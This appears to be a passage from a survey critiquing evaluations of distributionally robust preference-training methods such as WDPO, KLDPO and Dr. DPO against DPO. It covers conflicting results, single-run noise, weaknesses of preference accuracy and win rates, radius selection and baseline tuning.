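The emotion test has ten scores for each model: an average and a worst-group accuracy on each of five test sets. WDPO beat DPO on nine of the ten with Qwen, but lost to it on nine with Llama. Many of the Llama differences are small compared with the variation between the three runs, so the cautious conclusion is that WDPO helped Qwen and did not help Llama.

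How Dr. DPO compares with DPO depends on the measure. On Llama-3.2-1B, it did worse than DPO on all ten emotion scores but had the best leaderboard average of the four methods. The leaderboard averages differ by less than a point and have no error estimates, so they don't establish that Dr. DPO is better. Because the two tests rank the methods differently, a ranking from one can't replace a ranking from the other.

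WDPO's results on IFEval also conflict. With the 1B Llama model, Xu and colleagues found that it scored up to 4 points higher than DPO, while Jian and Yang found that it scored 3.4 points lower. One possible cause is the strength of WDPO's penalty, which depends on gradients with respect to the embeddings. A strength that suits one training set-up may be far too high or too low for another.

Robust reward models show a similar reversal. With Gemma-2B, total variation training at a small radius slightly raised the average RewardBench score. With Mistral-7B, every radius tested lowered it from 79.3% to 78.8% or less.

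The same experiments show that a single run can make a usually harmful setting look best. In one run with Gemma-2B, a radius of 0.4 gave the best RewardBench score, 74.6%, compared with 71.7% for ordinary training. Averaged over five runs, that radius scored 61.0%, compared with 72.3% for ordinary training. Many of the leads in the first table, including those of SRPO, KLDPO and RPO, come from single training runs.

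### What the measures leave out

Researchers can calculate preference accuracy without a judge, using labels from any group of people, so it is convenient for testing preference shift. But it covers only responses already in the dataset, and a model can rank a pair correctly while still being far more likely to write the worse response.

Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40. After training, the values are −55 and −42. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 2) = 0.7, so the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the model is still about 440,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one.

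Comparing the two probabilities directly avoids this problem. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* does this in its RewardBench test of PPO models. However, every additional token lowers a response's probability, so a direct comparison tends to favour short responses.

Win rates are based on what the model writes, so they are better suited to testing new prompts. But they also depend on the preferences of the judge, such as GPT-4. The judge can compare two summaries of an unfamiliar news article, but it can't show whether a model trained on professionals' preferences also serves beginners unless its instructions describe what beginners want. Answer length can also distort win rates, and SRPO's extra rounds of revision made the comparison harder to interpret.

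Using a reward model as the judge has a further problem if the same model produced the training labels, as ArmoRM did in the multi-objective test by Xu and colleagues. If ArmoRM rates confident-sounding answers as more correct than they are, a model that learns from its labels to sound confident will score well on correctness.

Exam benchmarks can show whether preference training has damaged a model's skills, but not whether the learned preferences carry over to new users or subjects. A method that didn't change the model at all would keep the same benchmark scores without making people like its answers any more.

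Comparing methods at equal KL distances from the reference policy, as Tang and colleagues did, would help with all three measures, but most comparisons in this field don't do this.

### How researchers chose the radius

Ideally, a developer would set the radius to match the largest shift worth guarding against. But nobody has measured the distance between, say, Reddit posts and news articles in the units these methods use, so researchers have to choose the radius some other way.

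Xu and colleagues describe no rule for choosing WDPO's penalty or KLDPO's temperature. The WDPO penalty ranged from 50 to 100 in the emotion experiment and from 0.005 to 0.01 in the leaderboard experiment, a difference of more than a thousand times. KLDPO's temperature ranged from 0.005 to 5. These ranges give developers very little guidance for choosing values for a new model and dataset.

Jian and Yang chose settings using validation data without a shift. This was fair to the other methods, but it selects settings for ordinary accuracy rather than for protection against a shift. That may be why TPO's gains on Llama were about as large without a shift as with one. In their test with reversed labels, they tuned all the methods on validation data with correct labels. Developers who distrust their labels would first need a validation set they trust to tune this way.

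For total variation DPO, the paper reports scores on the new datasets for every radius and uses those same scores to identify the best radii. The text gives 0.5 as the best radius for MT-Bench, but the results table does not include 0.5 and shows the highest score at 0.4.

Choosing the radius by its validation score on the familiar data instead would have been risky, because radii of 0.8 and 1 scored almost the same on Unified-Feedback. On HHH Alignment, a radius of 0.8 did modestly better than DPO, but a radius of 1 did much worse.

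If developers have preference data from several domains, a better procedure would be to train on some of them, choose the radius on another, and keep one more for the final test. This would at least select for performance on unfamiliar data, though the shift between these domains might not resemble the shift in actual use.

### A well-tuned ordinary baseline

Researchers in image recognition have already faced this problem. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with methods designed for new domains, including the worst-group training of Sagawa and colleagues. They tuned all the methods under the same conditions and found ordinary training very hard to outperform. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

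Supporters of min-max training can reply that those tests used a different kind of shift. When a classifier is trained on photographs and tested on drawings, reweighting the photographs cannot supply the missing drawings. Worst-group training is meant for known groups whose proportions change, and Sagawa and colleagues found large gains on that problem once they added regularisation.

The reply is sound, but it applies only when the test shift matches the shift in the objective. Most tests in the first table don't meet that condition. SRPO, KLDPO and WDPO were all tested on new domains or tasks, much as the image classifiers were.

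Unequal tuning can affect a comparison with DPO under any shift. In the emotion tests, Jian and Yang tuned TPO's additional settings but kept β and the learning rate the same for every method. SRPO's lead before revision was large in the news test, where Choi and colleagues barely tuned DPO, and small in the chat test, where they tuned every method. These two tests also used different models and prompts, so tuning may not fully explain the difference in SRPO's lead.

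A fair comparison would tune DPO's β, learning rate and number of training passes as thoroughly as the robust method's settings. The range of β searched matters most in comparisons with KLDPO, because KLDPO is closely related to DPO with a larger β. A search that stopped at 0.1 would leave out the DPO models most likely to match KLDPO.

### Comparisons by other groups

Nearly all the evidence comes from researchers testing their own method, which they know best and have the most reason to tune well. Tests by rival groups are a useful check, although rivals may have the opposite bias.

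Rivals report less favourable results. Besides Jian and Yang's mixed results for WDPO and Dr. DPO, Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for Dr. DPO, and Rashidinejad and Tian mostly got lower scores when they added an imitation loss to DPO, as RPO does. Different weights, models and datasets may explain some of these disagreements, but a method is of limited use to others if it works only with its designers' settings.

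Most comparisons come from researchers promoting their own method. Among the exceptions, Rakhmasari and colleagues tested group-robust DPO without a change of domain, while Karouzos and colleagues changed the domain but did not test a min-max objective. No published study appears to test several min-max methods against a carefully tuned DPO baseline on prompts from a new domain.
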